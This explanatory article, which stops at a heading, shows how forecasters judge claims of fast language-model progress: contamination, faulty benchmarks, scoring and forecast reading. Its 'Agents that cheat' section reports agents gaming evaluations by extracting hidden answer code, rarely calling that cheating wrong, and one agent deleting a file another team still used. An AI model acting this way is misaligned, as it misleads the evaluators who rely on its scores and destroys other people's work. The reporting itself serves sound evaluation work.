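# How forecasters evaluate claims that language models have rapidly gained capabilities

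## What is claimed when language models are said to have gained abilities quickly

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks on its own. Many researchers and company leaders believe that language models have gained abilities unusually fast, going from failing school mathematics to doing original research within about five years. Forecasters, who estimate the probability of future events, have to decide how much of this to accept, because their predictions depend on how fast they think models have improved so far.

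Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), the best language model correctly answered 6.9% of problems from high-school competitions. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils (Luong and Lockhart, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). In September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, found by the company's AI agents, that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. That settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company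 Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later.

The 6.9% is a score on MATH, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models). MATH has 12,500 problems, 5,000 of them for testing. The model writes its final answer inside a marked box, and a program scores only that answer, not the working, by comparing it with the correct one and treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. For a human baseline (the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions), Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time olympiad gold medallist got 90%. A benchmark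 reaches saturation when the best scores are so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models, and forecasters then need a harder one.

Some observers think the sequence of results already settles the question. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) argued that a sceptic from 2006 would have taken the news of September 2026 as the start of a runaway acceleration in AI. He also complained of people who name a feat that would change their minds, then name a harder one once a model performs it. The complaint is fair against anyone who picks the test after seeing the result. But an exam score and a proof are different kinds of evidence, and the four results came from different systems with different amounts of human help, so a person can accept all four and still doubt the conclusion others draw from them.

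### Five premises

The claim that models went from passing exams to doing original research within a few years rests on five premises.

1. The test scores measure ability. A score goes up when a model gets better at mathematics. It also goes up when the test questions or their answers are in the model's training data, which is called contamination.
2. The gain is faster than the earlier trend. Hendrycks and colleagues thought in 2021 that making models bigger would not be enough to solve MATH, so the later scores came as a surprise. Surprise alone doesn't establish a speed-up, since people can also misjudge a steady trend.
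3. The later achievements are research and not harder exams. The people who set an olympiad problem know its solution. An open problem is a question whose answer nobody knew when it was put to the model.
4. The results are correct, new and the model's own. A proof can contain an error, repeat a forgotten paper, or depend on an idea that a person supplied.
5. The ability extends beyond mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raised the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

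Evidence for one claim of rapid progress may not support another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company announces that its model has gone from taking exams in graph theory, the mathematics of networks, to doing research in it. The model scored 40% on a graph theory exam last year and 60% this year, and it has just solved an open problem. An outside group wrote the exam after the model's training ended and kept the questions secret, so the score is sound. But earlier versions of the model also gained 20 points a year, so progress has not sped up. Solving the open problem was real research, which specialists had tried and failed to do. A proof checker accepts the proof and nobody can find it in the literature, but an employee suggested the decisive step, as recorded in the logs. When a biologist asks the same model to design an experiment, the design is no better than last year's.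 The score is valid and the mathematics is new and correct, but the company has no evidence of acceleration, of discovery without human help, or of research ability in other fields.

Real cases are mixed in the same way. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that a computer check gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes proof, and that the proof relied heavily on a strategy the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out over several years.

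Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises should not be 90% sure of the whole claim. If the premises were independent, the probability that all five hold would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. They are not quite independent, because leaked exam answers, for example, would inflate both the score and the apparent speed of the gain. Still, the whole claim cannot be more likely than its least likely premise.

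### Once, reliably, or in everyday use

People also mean different things when they say that a model "can" do something. Sometimes they mean that it has done it once, at great cost. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by working at the same time and passing messages to one another. They took 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Quanta Magazine reported an estimate from Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI that the computing cost several million dollars, while Aaronson put it at $15 million or more. OpenAI had started agents on every open Millennium Prize Problem and a few others, then moved agents to Navier–Stokes after they had solved a related question. The proof shows that such a result is possible, but not how often an attempt would succeed or what a mathematician with an ordinary subscription should expect.

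Measuring a model's reliability takes many attempts. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that models had solved 57% of these problems at least once by October 2025. But the best score at the end of that year was only 40%, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The two figures differ because different models solve different problems, and because a model that gets a problem right on one attempt may get it wrong on the next. Another measure of reliability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. Todd reported that in April 2026 the 80% time horizon, as measured by the evaluation group METR, reached three hours. A model at that level succeeds about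 four times in five on tasks that would take a person three hours, which makes it useful but risky to rely on without checking the output.

Everyday use is different from ability because it also depends on price, access and habit. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints (papers that authors post before a journal reviews them) acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, which suggests that mathematicians often use AI without having it do the mathematics. These figures count only what authors choose to disclose, so part of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose their use.

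### How to read a forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0% to 100%, that an event will happen by a stated date. It needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event happened, and small differences in those rules matter a good deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is stricter because it requires the system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. A proof found with some human guidance and posted on a company's website might count for the experts' question but not for the one on Metaculus.

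When the unknown is a date or a quantity, forecasters give percentiles. By their estimate, the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below the 25th percentile, an even chance of falling below the median (the 50th percentile), and a one-in-four chance of falling above the 75th. In June 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus, from only 17 people, put the 25th percentile for the date of the event before 2030, the median at December 2035, and the 75th percentile at August 2045.

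A panel's forecasts show both how unsure each expert is and how much the experts disagree. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, and its first results covered 339 experts. One question was what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert said 18%, compared with about 4% in late 2024. Each expert also gave a 25th and a 75th percentile to show their own uncertainty, and the typical answers were 9% and 28%. The experts also disagreed with one another, with a quarter giving medians of 9% or less and another quarter giving medians of 30% or more.

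Murphy and colleagues combined the two by pooling everyone's forecasts into a single distribution and splitting its variance (a measure of spread) with a standard identity:

total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of the forecasters' means

For the working-hours question, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 53% of the total spread and disagreement between them for 47%. The split was close to even across all the questions that allowed the calculation. Readers therefore miss a lot if they see only the 18%, and about half of the spread if they see only the range of experts' medians.

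### Who the forecasters are

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually on world events. Most of those on the LEAP panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The others did very well on a public site run by Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of superforecasters. Their reputation depends on being right, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong damages it. They also have a stake in whether AI will forecast better than they do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argued for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them, which is a sensible position but also suits the company's interests. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers-advice organisation's comparison of forecasting groups, noted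 that superforecasters tend to know less about AI than specialists do, and that skill at predicting near-term politics may not carry over to a new technology.

AI researchers, by contrast, understand the technology, but few have practised forecasting, and their answers can be hard to reconcile. In one large survey that 80,000 Hours described, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people, yet only a 20% chance that all occupations could be automated by 2079. These answers seem inconsistent because an occupation is a set of tasks. Surveys have usually paid such experts only for taking part, if at all, so careless answers carried no penalty. LEAP adds prizes for accuracy. Who agrees to answer also matters. Of LEAP's expert respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common,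 compared with 14% of the people invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave those respondents less weight, the overall results hardly changed.

Evaluation groups such as Epoch AI and METR build the tests and publish the measurements that most other forecasters start from. They gain influence when people treat their benchmark as the standard, and lose some of it when the benchmark saturates or turns out to be flawed. This gives them a reason to be careful, but also to think that whatever they measure is important.

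Scenario writers describe a possible future in detail, often month by month. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, an account of very fast progress. Vivid detail attracts attention and makes errors easy to find. Readers often misjudge what kind of forecast a scenario is. Todd pointed out that *AI 2027* described the course of events its writers considered most likely, their modal forecast, and that this came earlier than their median forecast. For example, if someone gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total probability first passes 50%. If 2027 goes by without the event, that person has not made much of a mistake.

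Leaders of AI companies have the most to gain from a bold forecast, because it helps them raise money and draws attention to their products. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Later that year, the average LEAP expert gave a somewhat similar scenario of rapid progress a 23% chance of happening by 2030. The leaders' forecasts still deserve some weight, because they see models that nobody outside has seen. In August 2026, people at OpenAI were already training the model that would solve the Navier–Stokes problem a week or so later, but outside forecasters had no way to test it.

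AI systems have recently begun to make forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best forecasting bots. The professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance.

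## Whether a higher test score shows a higher ability

The first of the five premises is that test scores measure ability. A benchmark is a sample of a few dozen to a few thousand of the problems that someone could have written on its subject. When a new model answers more of the benchmark's problems correctly than an old one, a forecaster infers that it would also do better on problems outside the sample. That inference can fail if the new model had already seen the answers, had better tools or more attempts, or cheated, or if the answer key has errors. Comparisons with people can also mislead if the people worked under worse conditions than the model.

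### Questions the model has already seen

Researchers publish many benchmarks on the internet, where developers also gather training text. Developers try to remove test questions from that text, but outsiders can rarely inspect it. Outsiders can instead write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from any language model. Models might score lower on the new problems just because they were harder, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match with people. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new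 one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, scored about the same on GSM8k and the new problems. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. The models could therefore do the arithmetic, although contamination had raised some of their scores by a few points.

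Zhang and colleagues suspected that the strongest models could solve such problems anyway, so having seen them in training made little difference. Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and the company is unlikely to have removed the problems from the training data of only that model. This is less reassuring for a hard benchmark, because remembering an answer helps most when a model can't work it out.

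Math competitions supply hard new problems every year, and *MathArena* (2025) built a continuing test from them, which then had 162 problems from seven competitions. A related paper, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025), tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each of the contest's six problems requires a full written proof. Four judges with experience of national olympiad teams or their selection rounds marked the proofs out of a total of 42 points. Most of the 11 models scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of those available before the exam, got about 25%. A DeepSeek model got 30%, but it came out after the problems were public, so it may have been trained on discussions of them.

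Leading models were already matching top human contestants in competitions that mark only the final answer. They did worse on exams that required proofs, partly because they often generalized from a pattern in small cases without proving it, which can still produce the right final answer. A high score on a test of final answers, such as MATH, was therefore weak evidence that a model could write a proof.

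Models soon closed that gap. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's gold-medal model wrote full proofs for new olympiad problems. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USA olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later publication about MathArena. The 2025 scores are more than a year out of date as evidence of a limit on what language models can prove.

Contamination has also turned up in leading models in programming. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source software projects, and in each the model must fix a reported problem so that the code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to try to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal remembered material. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original programmer's fix or details of the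 task description word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning included information about the setting memorized from the software's release notes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting scores on it. It did not estimate how many points this exposure added, so a forecaster cannot subtract the effect from old scores.

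Some newer benchmarks avoid the problem by using questions that nobody can answer yet. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), for example, introduced 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, so no solutions could have been in the training data of earlier models.

### Faulty questions and faulty marking

The same OpenAI investigation found that many SWE-bench Verified tasks were unfair. The company audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention.

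The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. If a model without inside knowledge failed all 82, it could score no more than about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so it was already close to that maximum. A forecaster who saw only the slowing scores might have concluded that models were reaching the limit of their programming ability. A score well above 84% would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

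FrontierMath had errors on a larger scale, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version in June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that 42% of problems had contained errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

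Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time because few people can check the problems. The first example Epoch AI made public contained a nonsensical formula, and apparently nobody reported it until *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* did. The problem's author confirmed the mistake.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting the benchmark raised all models' scores and left their ranking broadly the same. The old version therefore understated what models could do, but it was still a fair guide to which model was better. Comparing a score from 2025 with one from late 2026 is no longer safe unless Epoch AI has recalculated the older score on the corrected problems, as it has for some models.

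Marking is another source of error, especially for proofs, which a program can't check against a single right answer. Petrov and colleagues tried three language models as markers and gave each one a marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while human judges had given them 0.9. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, came much closer to the judges but favoured the work of OpenAI's models. For the 2026 olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* used a jury of three models from different companies, and people then reviewed every solution by hand, which is a good reason to trust the 98.2%. Small ambiguities in the marking schemes were a major cause of disagreement between the jury and the human reviewers.

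### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but for some time most people did not know this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to both the problems and the solutions. Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about these arrangements.

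OpenAI's access to the answers is not evidence that it misused them, but it matters because a company that has the answers could train a model on them. It could also use them in subtler ways, such as choosing the version of a model that does best on the test. Other developers can't do this, because Epoch AI may not share the problems without OpenAI's written permission.

Epoch AI replied that a benchmark of this size needs a wealthy funder, and that Epoch was free to test any model and publish the results. It admitted that it should have told contributors more, and promised to disclose funding and access in future. It set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If OpenAI's models did much worse on those 50 than on the rest, that would suggest they had benefited from OpenAI having the other solutions.

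The 50 problems are too few to reveal a small effect. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. A score inflated by 30 points would therefore stand out, but a 5-point inflation could easily be mistaken for chance.

### Tools, attempts and money

Two tests of the same model can give different scores even when both are run honestly. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath for its model o3-mini, while Epoch AI got a lower figure. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as saying that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power, or a different set of problems, but that it lacked "full insight into their methods". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists one FrontierMath set with 180 problems and another with 290, so you can't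 tell from the benchmark's name alone which questions a model answered.

Epoch AI publishes its own testing conditions in detail. On FrontierMath, a model may write and run Python programs and use up to one million tokens. Once it has used 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next step. A developer that sets a larger limit could get a higher score from the same model.

A model's score can rise substantially just because a test allows more attempts at each problem. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. If a test counts a problem as solved when at least one of four independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The increase is usually smaller in practice, because a model tends to solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Still, a forecaster who compares last year's score from one attempt with this year's best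 of four may mistake the effect of extra attempts for an improvement in ability.

Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. In the test by Petrov and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-pro cost $228 for four attempts at each of the six olympiad problems and averaged 1.2 points out of 42. The highest-scoring model, from DeepSeek, cost 91 cents.

Developers also choose what to publish, so they can pick the benchmarks and instructions that make a model look best. Zhang and colleagues used the same instructions for every model and warned that their scores could therefore be lower than those developers reported. Outside testing helps but is not always fully independent. OpenAI had the right to review and approve what METR (2026) published about its model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but would not want the public to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

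### Agents that cheat

Models that work as agents can run programs, search files and sometimes use the internet, which gives them ways to pass a test without doing the task. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The score depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. When METR counted them as failures, as it normally does, the model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. The estimate was 71 hours when METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Counting them as failures is the cautious choice, but it can understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.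 METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol have also tried to cheat on tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model examined attempted to cheat in the institute's cybersecurity tests. When the institute asked the models about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. The institute's staff read transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated the capability scores they publish. NIST, the US standards agency, also used human reviewers to confirm cases of cheating, including some on SWE-bench Verified.

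More recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measured this for 20 models on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

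These rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal noted. A forecaster cannot correct a score on another test by subtracting one of these rates, because the opportunities to cheat are different. The rates are more useful for deciding which models' transcripts to read most closely.

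### Which people, under what conditions

Many claims about AI compare a model with people, but the data on people is often limited. The human baseline for MATH came from six students. A larger dispute concerns ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark in which models and people give probabilities for future events. Epoch AI pointed out that contamination is not a problem here because nobody knows the outcomes when the models make their forecasts.

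When Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* came out in October 2025, predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters ranged from one or two years to 15. The institute extended the trend in its scores and projected parity in November 2026. Mammoth Times' *The Death of the Gut Feeling* repeated that date in January 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably already reached that level.

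The best of these systems came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A statistical test of whether superforecasters were more accurate than Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the superforecasters' favour 41% of the time. The result is compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a small real difference.

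ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated figures such as share prices, and they suit a system that can look up a lot of data quickly. Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and more often require judgement about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

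Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejected the comparison, objecting that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024 and that AI systems two years later were answering different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but it agrees that this method becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment cited a randomised trial in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

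Good Judgment also complained that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, seemed little different from dataset questions. In an earlier post, it had relayed a superforecaster's warning that with enough AI entries, one would eventually pass the human mark by luck. The company also suspected that models were copying the market prices they were given. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, where 1 is the maximum.

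An outside analysis supports part of that suspicion but also raises doubts about the superforecasters. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's 527 forecasters with the market prices they had received. Of those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for multiple tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their parity on these questions may partly reflect that both stayed close to a market price that neither clearly beat.

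The baseline may also be too demanding. A reader of the institute's 2025 article objected that it compared a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. A group's median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast, so a model could be less accurate than the median and still be more accurate than most of the individuals. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

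Tests with a more recent human baseline have mixed results. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of contests and other analyses by Metaculus, found bots competitive with active forecasters but still worse than the best of them. Good Judgment noted that Metaculus had reported a large lead for its professional forecasters in every quarterly contest. But the lead in Wilson's summer 2026 results was too small to distinguish from chance. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a bot from the company Preseen came third, behind two people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged the best people and the best bots too close to tell apart.

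A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, thought language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville now considers them close, but compares the tournaments to exhibition matches and does not think they prove that bots are equal to people.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its main objection is sound. The evidence shows that the best AI systems forecast about as well as skilled people on fairly short-term questions, but not that they match a team of superforecasters who discuss a question and keep updating their forecasts. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in fall 2026. Good Judgment wants a continuing contest instead, with updated forecasts and questions from real decision-makers, because a single new round would also soon go out of date.

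### Checks before accepting a score

A forecaster who sees a new score can ask six questions about it.

1. Are the questions newer than the model? If not, a score on a more recent exam of similar difficulty is better evidence.
2. Has anyone audited the benchmark? Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version, and a score higher than the share of sound questions suggests that the model had seen the answers.
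3. Who ran the test, and how? The best comparison comes from an outside group that gave both models the same tools, token limit and number of attempts. A developer's own score may show the model at its best and not under typical conditions.
4. Did anyone read the transcripts? For an agent, it helps to know the score both with cheating counted as failure and with those attempts left out. If the two are far apart, the forecaster should use a wide range and not a single number.
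5. Who were the people in the human baseline? It matters when they took the test, whether they could work together, and whether the figure is for one person or for a group's median.
6. Could the gain be luck? FrontierMath's hardest tier has 43 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 60% there, which is about four more problems solved, could easily be chance. On a test with 1,205 problems the standard error is about 1.4 points, and chance would almost never produce such a rise.

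## Whether a gain is faster than the trend

The second premise is that models improved faster than their earlier record suggested they would. Even a sound score may be rising only at its usual pace. To test the premise, a forecaster has to specify the earlier trend and the scale for measuring both it and the new result, because the same results can show a jump on one scale and not on another.

Suppose a model must get 20 independent steps right to solve a problem. At 90% accuracy per step it solves 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of such problems, and at 99% it solves 0.99²⁰, or 82%. A gain of nine percentage points in accuracy per step therefore raises the share of problems solved by 70 points. If the error rate per step starts at 20% and halves every year, the share of problems solved goes from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78% over four years. The error rate falls at a steady pace, but the model's scores seem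 to take off and then level out.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this effect in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. In one of their examples, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on sums and multiplications, and scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If abilities appear without warning, extrapolating trends is of little use for predicting them.

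Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* The original scoring gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden rise became gradual. Using more test questions, they also found that small models that had seemed to score zero got a few answers right. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

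Later work supported parts of both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold. This happened even with scoring rules that gave partial credit, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain every case.

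A forecaster who sees a sudden rise should look for a finer measure of the same ability before concluding that progress has sped up. The rise may still matter a great deal in practice. One wrong step invalidates a 20-step proof, so raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% can turn a useless prover into a useful one.

### Why percentages mislead near 0 and 100

A percentage score has a floor and a ceiling, so even steady improvement tends to look slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end. Forecasters can partly correct for this with log-odds. If p is the share of questions a model gets right, then

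log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Lower scores are negative, higher ones are positive, and there is no limit in either direction.

When Todd explained why his forecasts had been too low, he wrote that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as one from 10% to 20%. The two rises are similar in log-odds. The first is a gain of 0.71 (from −3.89 to −3.18), and the second is a gain of 0.81 (from −2.20 to −1.39). A rise from 10% to 12%, which is also two percentage points, adds only 0.20. But treating every doubling as equal works only for low scores. A rise from 40% to 80% adds 1.79, and a score of 80% cannot double.

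Steady progress in log-odds is a convenient assumption that does not always hold. In the example with 20 steps, the yearly gains in log-odds are 2.5, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.8, which looks like a slowdown even though the error rate halves every year. Log-odds also magnify small differences near the ends of the scale. On a test of 300 questions, three more correct answers can raise a score from 1% to 2%, which adds 0.70 to the log-odds, about as much as going from 50% to 67%.

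### FrontierMath scores from 2024 to 2026

People often illustrate the speed of progress with FrontierMath scores that come from different tests: 2% at first, about a quarter with OpenAI's o3, 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026.

| Date | Best score | What it refers to | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | under 2% | original problems, tested by Epoch AI | below −3.9 |
| December 2024 | about 25% | o3 before release, tested by OpenAI | −1.1 |
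| April 2025 | about 10% | o3 as released, tested by Epoch AI | −2.2 |
| December 2025 | 40% | original problems | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | corrected problems | 2.8 |

The first three scores cover what are now Tiers 1 to 3, because Epoch AI had not yet added the harder Tier 4. The 40% fits the best results on Tiers 1 to 3 at the time. The 94% probably covers the same tiers, since Todd presented the two figures together. It must refer to the corrected version, because the old one had too many faulty problems for a model to score 94%.

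The sharpest rise, from 2% to about 25% in a month, depends on combining Epoch AI's test with OpenAI's. Progress looks steadier without OpenAI's figure, and steadier still after a rough correction for the faulty problems. If a third of the old problems were impossible to answer correctly, old scores of 2%, 10% and 40% correspond to 3%, 15% and 60% of the sound problems. Between each of these scores and the next, ending at 94%, the average monthly gains in log-odds are 0.35, 0.27 and 0.26.

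The same scores rose by 2.4 percentage points a month in the first period, 5.6 in the second and 3.8 in the third. In log-odds, however, the second period was no faster than the others. By this rough calculation, progress on FrontierMath was very fast but did not speed up after the benchmark's launch. These scores can't be used to tell whether progress was slower before November 2024.

### One scale from many benchmarks

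Most benchmarks don't last long enough to show a long trend. Epoch AI notes that they tend to saturate within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore joins many of them into a single scale, and Epoch AI built the first version from nearly 40. The method gives each model an ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a, which reflects how sharply scores rise with ability. It then finds the values that best reproduce the known scores:

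expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Equivalently, the log-odds of a score equal a(θ − b), so each extra point of ability adds the same amount of log-odds on a given benchmark, whether the model started weak or strong.

An invented example shows how this connects models that have no useful test in common. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A middle one scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one. A new model scores nearly 100% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the middle model is 2.2 units (the log-odds of 90%) above the old one, and the new model is 2.2 units above the middle one. The two gains are equal, which neither benchmark could have shown on its own.

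Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. As with degrees on a thermometer, differences between scores are meaningful, but ratios are not, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. Epoch AI is confident that the ECI follows a single underlying factor, but says the factor is hard to interpret. A straight line on the ECI means steady progress by this measure, but stretching the upper part of the scale would turn the same line into an acceleration.

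### Measuring tasks in human time

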